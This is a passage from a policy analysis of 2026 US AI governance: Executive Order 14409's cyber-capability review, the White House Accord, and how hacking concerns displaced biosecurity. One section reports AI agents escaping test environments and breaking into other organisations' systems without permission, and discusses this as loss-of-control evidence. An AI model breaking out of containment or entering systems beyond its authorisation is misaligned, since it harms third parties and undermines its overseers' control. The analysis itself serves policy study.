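That month Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* reports that Bessent then spent months steering the administration away from its hands-off approach.

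Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models before release. The White House was also working on guidance that would let agencies use new Anthropic models, although the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" two months earlier. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines.

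Technology companies and other White House officials objected. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of industry executives but withdrew it at the last minute, reportedly because he thought it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

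### What Executive Order 14409 does

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury for finding and fixing software flaws, and directs prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking that involve AI.

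The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, so a model that could help design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review. *Five Things*, from the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), called biology's absence conspicuous.

Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about how much the order changed. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, called it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. CSIS doubted that it would change what developers did, since the leading ones had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. CSIS's view is more convincing on what the order requires of companies. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that companies don't have to share anything, and the order rules out using its review process to create a licensing requirement.

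The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps in the order: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. The order also relies on money that Congress has already provided. Yet according to the same report, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, a much stronger step than anything in the order.

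In early August, the White House met with leading AI companies to settle how the review would work. Officials kept the resulting rules private, and smaller developers complained, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government looks at anything besides hacking.

### Why hacking could move ahead of biology

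Software flaws are easier to verify than biological instructions. When Mythos found the flaw in OpenBSD, its maintainers could confirm it, repair it and let Anthropic publish the details. Nobody can safely test a chatbot's advice on producing a pathogen in the same way, because that would mean making one.

Researchers use substitute tests, and the good ones are expensive. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, whose essay mattsbiodefense summarises, estimated that a question-based test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a proper laboratory trial costs millions. He thought only one laboratory trial so far had been large enough. Written exams had once made biological risk easier to measure than most AI dangers, but by 2026 officials could see a completed attack in a hacking test rather than an exam score.

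Hacking also already costs identifiable companies money. Anthropic estimated the global cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, though it said the figure was hard to estimate precisely. Banks and software companies bear much of the risk, and their executives have access to the treasury secretary. An engineered pandemic could cost far more, but there are no regular victims to lobby for preventing one.

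The government also had a use for the technology. Federal agencies rushed to get access to Mythos, and mattsbiodefense relays a report that Anthropic placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency to help it use the model in cyber operations. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits the equivalent use of AI to make biological weapons, so fewer officials had reason to seek a model with those abilities.

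### When AI agents broke in by themselves

Official lists of AI risks had included loss of control since 2023, usually near the end and without examples. In 2026, incidents at AI companies provided examples. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

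Biden's 2023 order had listed cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as separate examples of dangerous abilities. An agent that breaks into a company without being told to fits both, so officials who had prepared for criminals using AI to hack could see loss of control as part of the same problem. Their cybersecurity agencies also already knew how to investigate a break-in. The incidents are strong evidence that companies had failed to contain their agents during tests, but weaker evidence for the larger fear that people might be unable to shut such a system down.

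In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI (Bilge, 2026). "Critical" is the top rating in OpenAI's safety rules. In 2025 the company had justified its biological safeguards on the same grounds, that it could not rule out a danger.

Automated AI research has had less effect on policy so far. Anthropic's June essay *When AI Builds Itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company put into use. The fear is that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which will speed up the work further. The other dangers, including biological ones, would then arrive sooner, so automated research doesn't compete with them as hacking does. None of the eight texts in the table makes automated research a separate category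 of risk, although Anthropic's proposals and one of the bills before Congress address it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
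2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

The accord brought biology back into a general White House text on AI, four months after the June order left it out. The sentence about unintended access covers only computer systems, so it addresses only part of the loss-of-control problem. An AI model that misled its developer without breaking into any system would have to come under the general monitoring of models' behaviour.

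The signatories accepted no new legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought the companies were already accepting responsibility for safety. The text allows the measures to be made law later.

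### Biology's return in autumn 2026

Warnings about biological weapons had increased before the accord. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which a Google DeepMind researcher said that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) called for several layers of defence to be in place before there is proof that AI can produce such weapons. On 10 September Anthropic disclosed its five cases of biological misuse.

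*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a September survey of over 100 specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Seventy percent thought AI already made it meaningfully more likely that someone would develop a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. That figure combines judgements about the present with forecasts, which look as far ahead as the one Amodei gave the Senate in 2023. The survey is good evidence of what security specialists fear, but it does little to establish what AI can do.

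Bettelheim and Owens reported that warnings about AI destroying humanity had drawn attention back to biology that week. Fear of losing control of AI added to concern about biological risks because people newly worried about catastrophe looked for a way it might happen. However, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, notes that quite a few scientists consider the existing precautions sufficient.

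### Panjabi's triggers

Raj Panjabi, a former senior biosecurity official in the Biden White House, thought that how frightened to be was the wrong thing to argue about. In 2023 he learned from the Situation Room that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

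He wanted similar agreements for AI. Panjabi objected that the accord left companies to decide when a risk had become serious enough to act on, and he proposed three triggers:

| Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators try to misuse models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools get watermarks and tracing, which link a design to the tool that made it |
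| AI proves to have greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Screening expands at DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

All three warning signs concern the step from a computer to a laboratory, where the evidence is weakest and where an attacker would have to succeed. They are therefore more useful than another high score on a biology exam. They would also commit officials to act on biological evidence even when most attention was on hacking.

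But the triggers are harder to observe than the spread of flu. Officials might not recognise an AI-generated sequence unless watermarks and tracing were already in place, so waiting for the second sign before introducing them could mean missing it. Establishing the third could require an expensive trial, and companies might release several new models before it ended. Some of the actions make sense without any trigger. The White House tightened DNA screening less than four weeks after Panjabi's article, and he had himself complained that the Senate's screening bill had not moved since January.

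### Displacement, addition or a cycle

One reading of 2026 is that cyber risks displaced biological risks as a policy priority. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says the Commerce Department's planned work with developers would focus particularly on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Eleven months later, Trump's order on frontier models covered none of these weapons.

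But the displacement did not extend far beyond that order. CAISI still tested for biological and chemical risks, and AI company heads asked Congress for mandatory DNA screening the same week Trump signed the order. Concern about hacking can't explain the weakness of biosecurity policy, because the administration had cut its biosecurity staff and missed its deadline for a new screening framework in 2025, months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos.

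The second reading is that governments simply added dangers to their lists. More than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California on 8 and 9 April to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. The meeting can't have been a response to the Mythos announcement, which came only the day before it began. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) used Mythos as an example of a risk that goes well beyond hacking, and called for a permanent forum where developers and weapons specialists would decide which abilities need limits. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee in 2026 puts a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or offensive cyber weapon" in a single clause.

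The texts generally added new dangers to their lists, but this doesn't show that each danger got the attention its place on the list implied. Listing a danger is easy, while testing for it takes specialists, secure laboratories and time. The June order, for instance, gave cybersecurity agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days, while NIST's work on DNA screening depends on funding it may not get.

In the third reading, policy follows the latest incident. Trump signed his order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The accord's sentence on unintended access followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and its mention of biosecurity came 19 days after Anthropic's disclosure. The sequence doesn't prove that each event caused the text that followed, since CAISI had been working on biosecurity all along. NSTM-6 also doesn't fit the pattern well, because it came from an order Trump had signed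 18 months earlier.

Over the period as a whole, policymakers generally added new risks to the agenda without dropping earlier ones, but the latest incident best explains what the White House did in any given month. Slower work on biology continued throughout. The danger is that biology would get the urgent treatment that hacking got in June only after a biological incident.

### Harms missing from all the lists

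Some critics object to the whole argument over which catastrophe should come first. Trade unions and campaigners had complained before Bletchley that governments were neglecting people who lost jobs or loans because of an algorithm, and researchers such as Deborah Raji feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from bias and privacy. These critics have more to complain about in the 2026 texts. Trump's June order doesn't cover jobs, privacy or discrimination, all of which Biden's order had covered at length.

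Voters seem to share some of these concerns. CSIS cites polls in which Americans worried about jobs and data centres near their homes, and overwhelmingly wanted federal regulation even if it slowed innovation. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require tests of certain AI systems before their release, so Congress could use pre-release testing to address these concerns too.

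The evidence that catastrophic risks pushed everyday harms aside is fairly good for the international summits, where jobs and access to AI became central once the hosts stopped concentrating on weapons, but weak for Washington. The Trump administration did little to restrain frontier AI between January 2025 and April 2026, and it wrote no rules on discrimination or lost jobs in that time either. Howard Lutnick had kept weapons testing at CAISI while attacking other safety work as censorship and regulation, so political preference explains the lack of such rules better than competition for attention does.
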